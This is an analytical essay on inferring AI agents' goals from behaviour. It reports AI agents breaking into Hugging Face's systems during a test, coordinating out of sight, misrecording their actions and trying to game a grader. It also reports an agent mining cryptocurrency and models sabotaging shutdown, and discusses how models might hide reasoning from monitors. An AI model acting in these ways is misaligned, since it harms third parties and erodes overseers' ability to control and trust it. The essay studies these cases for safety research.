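Even for an observer who knows that the agent plans well, instrumental convergence makes gathering computing power weak evidence about its goal. Bayes' rule shows how weak. Consider an AI that wants either to simulate human history or to prove theorems, with each goal equally likely at first. An AI that wants to simulate history has a 0.95 probability of gathering computing power, and one that wants to prove theorems has a 0.90 probability. After seeing it gather computing power,

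P(history | gathers) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

An act that serves only one of the goals is much more informative. Suppose the AI starts digitising old letters and parish registers, which it would do with probability 0.5 if it wanted to simulate history and 0.05 if it wanted to prove theorems. The probability that it wants to simulate history rises to 0.91.

| What the observer sees | Probability if the goal is history | Probability if the goal is theorems | Probability of history afterwards |
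|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers computing power | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Does not gather it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Digitises old records | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Does not digitise them | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

One observation of digitising provides as much evidence as 43 independent observations as weak as the first. Purchases of 43 data centres would not be independent observations, because an AI that has bought one is likely to buy another whatever its goal. The table also shows that declining computing power is better evidence than gathering it. Few agents would decline, so small differences between their reasons for declining matter more.

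The same convergence makes it easier to recognise that an agent exists. In the Arbital article *Instrumental Convergence*, an explorer on a distant planet finds huge metal pipes and superconducting cables. Builders with many different goals could use these to move matter and energy efficiently, whereas geology would almost never produce such cables. If geology would produce them on one in a million such planets, and either of the two AIs above would build them with a probability of about 0.9, finding them multiplies the odds of a builder by about 900,000. The explorer still has almost no evidence about whether the builder wants histories or theorems.

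MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, its behaviour will appear at least as directed towards the step as towards the outcome. For example, an AI that can find proofs only by acquiring computers will look at least as interested in computers as in proofs. In the simplest cases, an observer can't tell from the AI's choices whether it wants the computers for their own sake or only to find proofs.

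An agent's later actions in a project may therefore reveal more about its goals than its earlier ones. The Arbital article notes that an agent making diamonds and one making paperclips might get their energy in the same way, although diamonds don't need to contain iron. What an agent gives up is also evidence of its goals. If it shuts down half of its processors to preserve an archive, it probably isn't trying to prove as many theorems as possible.

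Greater ability could make early steps even less informative. The Arbital article points out that two strong chess engines are more likely than two weak ones to solve a problem the same way, because weak engines have more quirks. Similarly, very capable agents with different goals might settle on the same best way to collect energy.

The figure of 0.91 also depends on the observer having listed the right goals. An AI that wanted to predict how people will vote might digitise old letters to learn how people think. If the observer adds this as a third equally likely goal, with a 0.5 probability of digitising the letters, the probability that the AI's goal is history, given that it digitises them, falls from 0.91 to 0.48. For an unfamiliar machine, nobody knows how many such goals are missing from the list.

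### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

Bellot and colleagues assume away most of these difficulties and ask what an observer could still predict. In their setup, the observer knows what the agent is trying to maximise and sees how well each possible decision turns out. The agent always makes the decision that is best according to its world model, and that model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent. This last assumption, which they call grounding, is reasonable for an AI that has learned from a great deal of trial and error in that environment, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI's model is right anywhere else.

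In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and aims for as many patients as possible to get well. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, which has two levels, and on hidden differences that divide patients into five equally common types. Treatment A cures two of the types and B cures three, so the AI chooses B.

The hospital then uses the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which sets everyone's blood pressure to a level that only two of the five types had before. The table gives the share of patients who get well under two world models that both fit everything the observer has seen.

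| | Treatment A | Treatment B | The AI chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the second drug, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The models make the same predictions for the two types of patient whose blood pressure the drug doesn't change, but different predictions for the other three, because nobody has seen how those patients respond at the new level. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict its choice.

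Even so, an observer can sometimes exclude a decision. For this kind of case, their theorem compares the worst possible result of one treatment with the best possible result of the other:

Guaranteed advantage of B over A = b − (a + 1 − q)

Here q is the share of earlier patients who already had the new blood pressure, and a and b are the shares who had it and got well under treatments A and B respectively. Under the formula's assumptions, B always fails and A always works for patients without that blood pressure. If the result is still above zero, the AI will not choose A.

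In the example, q is 0.4, a is 0.2 and b is 0.4, so the guaranteed advantage is −0.4 for B and −0.8 for A, and the observer can't exclude either treatment. If 90 per cent of earlier patients had already had the new blood pressure, with a at 0.2 and b at 0.8, B's guaranteed advantage would be 0.5 and the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. The theorem is exact, so whenever the condition fails for every pair of decisions, each decision is best under some model that fits the data.

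Watching the agent in more environments tightens these limits. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and the observer doesn't know how, no amount of data will allow the observer to rule out any decision.

The results depend on knowing the agent's goal. The medical AI might have learned to value something that usually accompanies good health, such as a normal blood test. If the observer assumes nothing about how closely the two are linked, they again can't rule anything out in a new environment. If they assume that the AI counts at least 90 per cent of recovered patients as successes, the two guarantees are −0.64 and −0.82. Behaviour in one environment therefore helps to predict behaviour in another only if the observer already knows something about the goal, which is what someone studying an unfamiliar AI is trying to find out.

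Some questions about an agent's intentions stay open even when its goal is known. Bellot and colleagues prove that any record of an AI's behaviour is consistent with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair, in the sense that a person would have done equally well if they had belonged to another group. An observer therefore can't conclude from behaviour alone that the AI intends to be unfair.

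### Thirty-six characters played by one model

To test whether they can infer goals from behaviour, researchers need agents whose goals they already know. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (Starace and Soule, 2026) created such agents by instructing a small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, to play characters exploring a dungeon. Each character had one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine belief systems from Dungeons & Dragons, such as Lawful Good or Chaotic Evil, which combine an attitude to morality with an attitude to rules. This made 36 profiles.

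Starace and Soule trained classifiers on part of the resulting data of 10,338 games and about 1.2 million steps. The classifiers identified motivations with 98 to 100 per cent accuracy on games they had not seen. The best classifier identified belief systems only 34.0 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. It did best with Chaotic Evil characters, at 59.4 per cent, and worst with Lawful Neutral ones, at 23.2 per cent. Starace and Soule explain that a character might help a stranger out of kindness, because the rules require it, or to keep a balance between good and evil, whereas betraying a stranger fits fewer belief systems.

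We can learn little about instrumental goals from the near-perfect result for motivations, because the game made different motivations lead to different actions. A heavy golden idol, for example, attracted characters who wanted wealth and slowed down those who wanted speed. Outside the game, an agent that wanted speed might also collect gold, to pay for a faster vehicle. The experiment included many actions that suggest a particular goal, like digitising old records in the example above, and few that serve many goals, like gathering computers.

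Other features of the design made motivations easier to identify. Starace and Soule kept only games in which the character scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for acting in line with its profile. The classifiers also had access to questions the characters asked, such as one about the value of a sceptre.

Another possible explanation for the poor result on belief systems is that the model acted some of them badly, since no classifier can recover a belief that doesn't affect what a character does. When a warden offered one Chaotic Evil character power over helpless prisoners, the character reported the abuse to the authorities. The scoring system still gave this action 0.9 for fitting the profile. Starace and Soule suspect that Llama's safety training made such characters behave better than their profiles called for.

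Llama 3.1-8B, a small model, played every role, so the classifiers may have learned how it portrays greed or caution rather than how greedy or cautious agents behave in general. Starace and Soule tested this by applying the classifiers, without retraining, to three other models playing the same characters.

| Model playing the characters | Belief systems identified | Motivations identified |
|---|---|---|
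| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.0% | 98–100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.4% | 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.5% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 11.4% | 64% |
| Chance | 11.1% | 25% |

For the largest model, the classifier labelled 99 per cent of the games Lawful Good. Yet an independent check found that this model played its characters as faithfully as the others. Classifiers trained on each model's own games might do better, but Starace and Soule did not test this. The experiment suggests that signs learned from studying one familiar AI may not reliably reveal the goals of another.

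### An agent that knows it is watched

None of these characters had a reason to hide its profile. Starace and Soule expect accuracy to be substantially lower for agents that try to mislead the observer. Arghal and colleagues point out that an AI with goals its developers would reject might behave well, or fail a test on purpose, whenever that served those goals.

If an AI hides its goal, the probabilities in Bayes' rule change. Suppose the AI that wants to simulate history wants to hide that goal. When it thinks nobody is watching, it digitises old records with probability 0.5, as before. When it knows someone is watching, it does so with probability 0.05, just like the AI that wants to prove theorems. The observer then learns nothing from watching it, and the two goals remain equally likely. If the observer thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the AI knows it is being watched, the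 overall probability that a history-simulating AI digitises records is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.14. Seeing the AI digitise records then raises the probability that it wants to simulate history to only 0.74, instead of 0.91.

An AI could also imitate an agent with a goal that people like, so good behaviour under observation is better evidence of an AI's goal if an agent with a different goal would lose a lot by behaving the same way. Permanently giving up control of computers is stronger evidence than waiting, because computers would be valuable for almost any open-ended goal, while a patient agent loses little by behaving well for a few years.

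The formula from Bellot and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion if we replace blood pressure with whether anyone is watching. Let q be the share of the data in which nobody was watching. As q approaches zero, the guaranteed advantage of any decision over any other approaches −1, the lowest possible value. So even a very long record of good behaviour under observation can't rule out any decision the AI might make when unobserved. This holds only if the AI can tell the two situations apart. If it can't, it has to conceal its goal all the time, even when it could have acted on it safely.

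Researchers can also look inside the agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding what a neural network computes might reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, in a way that still holds in new situations. Arghal and colleagues took a step towards this by training classifiers to read GPT-OSS-20B's internal activity as the model moved around the grid. They recovered a rough map of where the agent and the goal square were, along with some of the moves the agent was planning. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map.

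Such a map helps researchers tell whether a model is mistaken or has a different goal. If the model moves away from the goal square while its internal map places that square ahead, it probably has the location wrong and is still trying to get there. But Arghal and colleagues had set the task themselves, so they knew which square to look for. Researchers who decoded an unfamiliar AI's plan to reach a data centre would still have to find out why it was trying to reach it.

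## What has been established about the motives of today's AI agents?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. Investigators could later read the agents' messages to one another, the records of their actions, and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked (their "chain of thought"), but still gave different accounts of what the agents wanted. An astronomer studying a Dyson sphere would have none of this evidence.

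### What did the agents want from Hugging Face?

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. To prove that it has succeeded, an agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that the software protects. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag without exploiting that weakness.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess risks from AI. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and set up a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

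OpenAI concluded in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Fortune (2026) had described the same motive in July. Wijk and colleagues thought the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the program that would grade them worked.

The best evidence for the second account is that the agents already had the answers. Within four hours, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task (Greenblatt 2026, a shorter post with the same title as the joint report). But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which led them to believe that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags. Because the agents didn't know this, they had little use for more answers, but information about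 the scorer seemed valuable.

Many of the agents also believed nobody could solve their task in the intended way. They may have been right, since no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluations. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Part of this difference may arise because an agent that solves its task quickly has less time to find the message board. But if the agents had simply liked breaking into things, solvable tasks should have come up more often.

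Wijk and colleagues also had AI systems read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The systems could assign several reasons to each agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
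| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 agents must have had both of the top two reasons, so these counts can't settle the disagreement. When each agent was assigned one main motive, it was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. Wijk and colleagues say the distinction between the two motives is often ambiguous, since an agent might want the records of earlier attempts to learn about the scorer. They did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

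The investigators had other reasons for caution. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Sol sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also deliberately misrecorded actions, although all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

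METR's account is still better supported, because it doesn't rest only on the classifications. The agents had the flags and worked at length to make them look legitimate, which also supports METR's account. But both accounts concern an instrumental goal. The agents wanted something from Hugging Face because they thought it would help them pass the test, and neither account establishes whether passing was itself a final goal.

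### A goal or a habit?

OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it, and received a reward, which made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their task during part of the training of a model behind the incident.

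This history fits at least two kinds of agent. One has learned to want a passing score and looks for whatever will produce it. The other has learned to search its surroundings whenever it gets stuck, whether or not it has reason to expect anything useful. Wijk and colleagues found some evidence of this habit. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them, and one that became an important coordinator hoped only that other agents' logs might contain something new.

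To help separate these explanations, researchers could tell a new group of agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. Agents that wanted to pass should then submit their flags and stop, while agents with a habit of searching might continue. If researchers instead gave the agents the scorer's code but no flags, METR's account predicts much less interest in Hugging Face, while OpenAI's predicts that agents would still go there for solutions.

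This experiment would be hard to run on the main model involved, because OpenAI deactivated it and restricted access to it. According to The Decoder, METR has also proposed asking whether agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions from the joint investigation.

Circumstances clearly affect how agents behave. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. Anyone who attributes this behavior to a fixed desire to break into computers would also have to explain why a change of setting can nearly eliminate it.

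### Did the agents care about each other, or about people?

Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. One had a large budget left, but other agents urged it to end its run early so that they could learn about the scorer. It agreed, reasoning that its own chance of passing might already be close to zero, because it had seen a flag it hadn't earned and believed the scorer would disqualify it for that.

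This makes the sacrifice weaker evidence of altruism, because an agent that cared only slightly about the others would still help them if it expected to lose nothing by helping. Another agent, which had proposed this kind of experiment, withdrew from a riskier version when it put the risk to its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent and the chance of any benefit at less than 5 per cent. The agents seem to have given some weight to both their own scores and the group's success.

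OpenAI thinks the agents cooperated because it trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and they carried this behaviour over to a channel that nobody had approved. Some agents may also have treated assignments from other agents as instructions. Researchers could distinguish concern for the group from a habit of cooperating by asking agents with a good chance of passing to give up that chance for the others.

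There is little evidence that the agents wanted to harm people. Fortune reports that Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's account of the attack, concluded that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive humans.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their task. One acknowledged this and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical concerns occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But no agent tried to alert a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Their behavior looks more like indifference to the people affected than hostility.

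The incident also partly resembles instrumental convergence. Agents working on many different tasks sought the same credentials and infrastructure, and one reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its peers. But they were copies of two models taking the same test, and all were pursuing much the same result, so we can learn little from them about what agents with different final goals would do.

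### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME seems to be a more direct example of an AI seeking computing power. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes it as an agent for programming and similar work, trained on more than a million recorded attempts at tasks. Its developers, affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that during training it used their processors to mine cryptocurrency (running calculations in return for digital money) and opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer.

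The developers wrote that these behaviours arose "without any explicit instruction", as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports. Tom's Hardware reports that the task didn't require them either, and that the mining took computing power away from ROME's training.

A human intruder could have left the same traces. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* (2026) reports that the developers first took the activity for an ordinary security breach and only later traced it to the model. Heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that they also ruled out that somebody had given the agent a hidden instruction. If they are right, the agent did the mining, but we still don't know why.

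Mining uses computing power to earn money. ROME already had access to the processors, so the mining does not show that it was seeking more computing power, unless it wanted the money to rent more processors. That is possible, since Axios points out that digital money could give AI agents a way into the economy, but the reported behaviour fits other explanations equally well.

ROME might have been imitating mining programs in its training data. Reinforcement learning might also have strengthened the behaviour by accident. The developers' method gives credit to whole segments of an agent's interaction with its environment, so it could reinforce a useless action that occurred in a segment that ended in success.

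What the agent did with the proceeds would help decide between these explanations. An agent that wanted money should check whether any had arrived, protect it, and eventually spend it. If researchers reran the model in a closed environment where mining paid nothing, such an agent should learn to stop, while one repeating a familiar program might continue. Evidence that it tried to rent processors with the money would support the instrumental explanation much more strongly than the mining does.

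### Testing for self-preservation

Researchers have tested one suspected motive, avoiding shutdown, by changing a model's instructions. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers instructed it to allow itself to be shut down, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

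One explanation is that o3 wanted to keep running, as instrumental convergence would lead us to expect. But o3 had also been told to work through all the problems, which it couldn't do if the computer shut down. It might have been trying to follow two conflicting instructions and prioritized the wrong one.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They first reproduced the behaviour with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rewrote the instructions to say that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else. The sabotage disappeared in Gemini, and also in o3 and another OpenAI model.

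This is good evidence against a strong desire to keep running, which should persist despite a clearer instruction, but it doesn't rule out a weak one. Suppose a model values staying on at 1 point, finishing its problems at 5 and obeying its most important instruction at 20. It will resist shutdown when it thinks finishing the problems is the most important instruction, and accept shutdown when its instructions give priority to allowing it. A model that places no value on staying on would behave the same way.

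Palisade's researchers continued the dispute in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), where they found that several newer models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown despite explicit instructions not to, in some conditions up to 97 per cent of the time. Models also resisted more when the instructions said they would never run again. Conflicting instructions don't explain that difference, since the added sentence changes only what happens to the model.

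Either self-preservation or role-play would explain the resistance. Human writing contains many stories in which a machine fights to stay alive, and the sentence might have prompted the model to continue one. A better test might separate the model's survival from the completion of its task by telling the model that another system will finish the remaining problems after the shutdown. A model whose only goal is to get the problems solved would then have no reason to resist, while one whose goal is to keep running would have as much reason as before.

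In the Hugging Face incident, agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and one went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". This is some evidence that many of those agents did not put their own continuation first, though it does not establish what they did want.

### The comparison with ape language

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) that researchers have been too quick to see hidden motives in AI systems. They compare research on AI scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues goals its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language.

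A chimpanzee called Washoe, who had learned some signs, once signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. Some people thought she had invented a name for it, but she might just have signed that she saw water and a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace trained another chimpanzee, Nim, and at first believed Nim was forming sentences. When he studied recordings of their sessions, he found that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made.

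Summerfield and colleagues think that researchers studying scheming are repeating three of the mistakes of that period by attributing human traits to a different kind of mind, relying heavily on striking anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what they are looking for. For example, someone who saw only the first Palisade result might have concluded that o3 feared being switched off. Changing the instructions revealed a simpler explanation, much as Terrace's second look at his recordings had.

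The comparison with Nim has limits. Researchers can return a language model to the same state thousands of times and change one word of its prompt, which nobody could do with Nim and his teacher's signs. An anecdote can also establish a risk even when it can't establish a motive. Hugging Face, for example, had to repair its systems whether the agents wanted scores, knowledge or company.

The joint report on the incident only partly answers the complaint about anecdotes. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts, but it has no comparison group, such as agents that faced the same impossible tasks and knew how the scorer worked. Its most vivid details, including agents' excitement at finding one another, are the kind of material Summerfield and colleagues warn about.

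### When beliefs and goals are both unknown

Researchers trying to build lie detectors for AI face a related problem. To test a detector, they need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has enough such examples.

One definition of strategic deception is systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. A stick insect misleads predators without trying to. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets it outside, without thinking about what its owner believes. A bluffing poker player acts on a view of what the opponent will think. Only the poker player is clearly deceiving strategically, and observers can't always tell which of the three a model resembles.

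One experiment rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically. It may have been planning to fool the monitor or may have simply acquired a reflex. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

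Role-play makes deception harder to label, because a model that thinks it is writing fiction for a researcher isn't trying to deceive anyone. In one test scenario, a model plays a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and must decide whether to tell the President about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and racing pulse, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts of this kind, it often said an AI researcher.

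A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. They think this false claim may have been sincere.

These problems arise because what an agent does depends on both what it believes and what it wants. Anyone who knows two of these can often work out the third. If a hungry animal walks past a bowl of food, it probably doesn't know the food is there. Observers can usually assume that an animal has a few basic goals, such as eating and escaping danger, and infer its beliefs from its behaviour. But a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain, so many combinations of them could explain the same action.

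The Hugging Face agents could have had a passing score on the first day by submitting their flags, but they spent days on elaborate research and an attack on another company. An observer who knew the real scoring rule, but not what the agents believed about it, might have concluded that they didn't care about their scores. Their false belief about the rule makes it more plausible that they did care, and investigators know about that belief only because the agents wrote it down.

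### How far can written reasoning be trusted?

Written reasoning is therefore the most useful evidence investigators have about the motives of current agents. Smith and colleagues consider it sound evidence for today's models, which struggle to carry out complicated deceptions without writing down their plans. When a model states that it intends to deceive someone, investigators usually have little doubt that what it does next should be labeled deception.

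According to OpenAI, the agents in the July incident stated plainly in their reasoning that they were trying to trick the automated grader. At least 20 per cent of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, but they did not seem interested in altering their written thoughts, where anyone could have read the plan. The investigators aren't sure why. One possibility is that the agents had not learned to be careful about what they wrote there, because OpenAI tries to avoid rewarding or punishing models for it.

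That openness might not last. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out but still act on them. Smith and colleagues add that more capable models might plan without writing anything, write in a code that humans can't read, or use systems that don't reason in ordinary language. A lie detector tested only on written plans might have learned to recognise the words of a plan, in which case it would miss any deception the model didn't put into words.

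The reason an agent writes down may also not be the real cause of its action. One check is whether the agent changes course when the reason no longer applies. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating research was looking for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the software in its test. When the agents it had assigned to the search found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, as one would expect if it had been honest about its reason. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it might have run out of time.

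### Looking inside, and planting goals to find

Researchers can also compare what a model writes with its internal activity. Arghal and colleagues read a map from inside a model, which helps to distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. The same approach could in principle work in harder cases, but motives are much harder to recognise than locations.

Smith and colleagues explain that a classifier that reads a model's internal activity can detect deception in new situations only if something similar happens inside the model each time it deceives. That may not be true. For example, a chess program might often uncover an attack by moving one piece out of another's way, and an opponent could learn to expect this. Yet the program may contain nothing that represents the tactic, because it chooses each move through a separate search of the possibilities. Similarly, deception might be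 a pattern in a model's behaviour with no recognisable counterpart in its internal activity.

To test these methods, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit the known errors of reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal.

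Three of the four teams found it. They could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only talk to the model. This suggests that inside access helps a great deal, although four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed. Finding a revealing document in the training data is also different from reading a motive in the model itself.

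Anthropic later had AI agents attempt the same investigation. A single agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of its attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded in 42 per cent. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties. Its investigating agent did best with tools for questioning the model only from outside. Tools for looking inside the model sometimes helped, but several methods that worked well on their own did not help the agent succeed more often. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

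These success rates help to interpret an audit that finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of having a hidden goal, and uses an audit that would find such a goal 42 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the probability of a hidden goal falls only to about 6 per cent. With an audit that succeeds 13 per cent of the time, the probability falls to about 9 per cent.

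Even those figures apply to natural goals only if they are as easy to find as planted ones. Smith and colleagues doubt that training reliably plants what researchers intend, because a model might instead learn a reflex that resembles the goal. They note that attempts to plant false beliefs only sometimes work, and that researchers have to check the result with the same uncertain methods they would use on any other model. Auditors of a model with a planted goal can at least compare their answer with what its makers were trying to teach it, but nobody has an answer to check against for ROME or for the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
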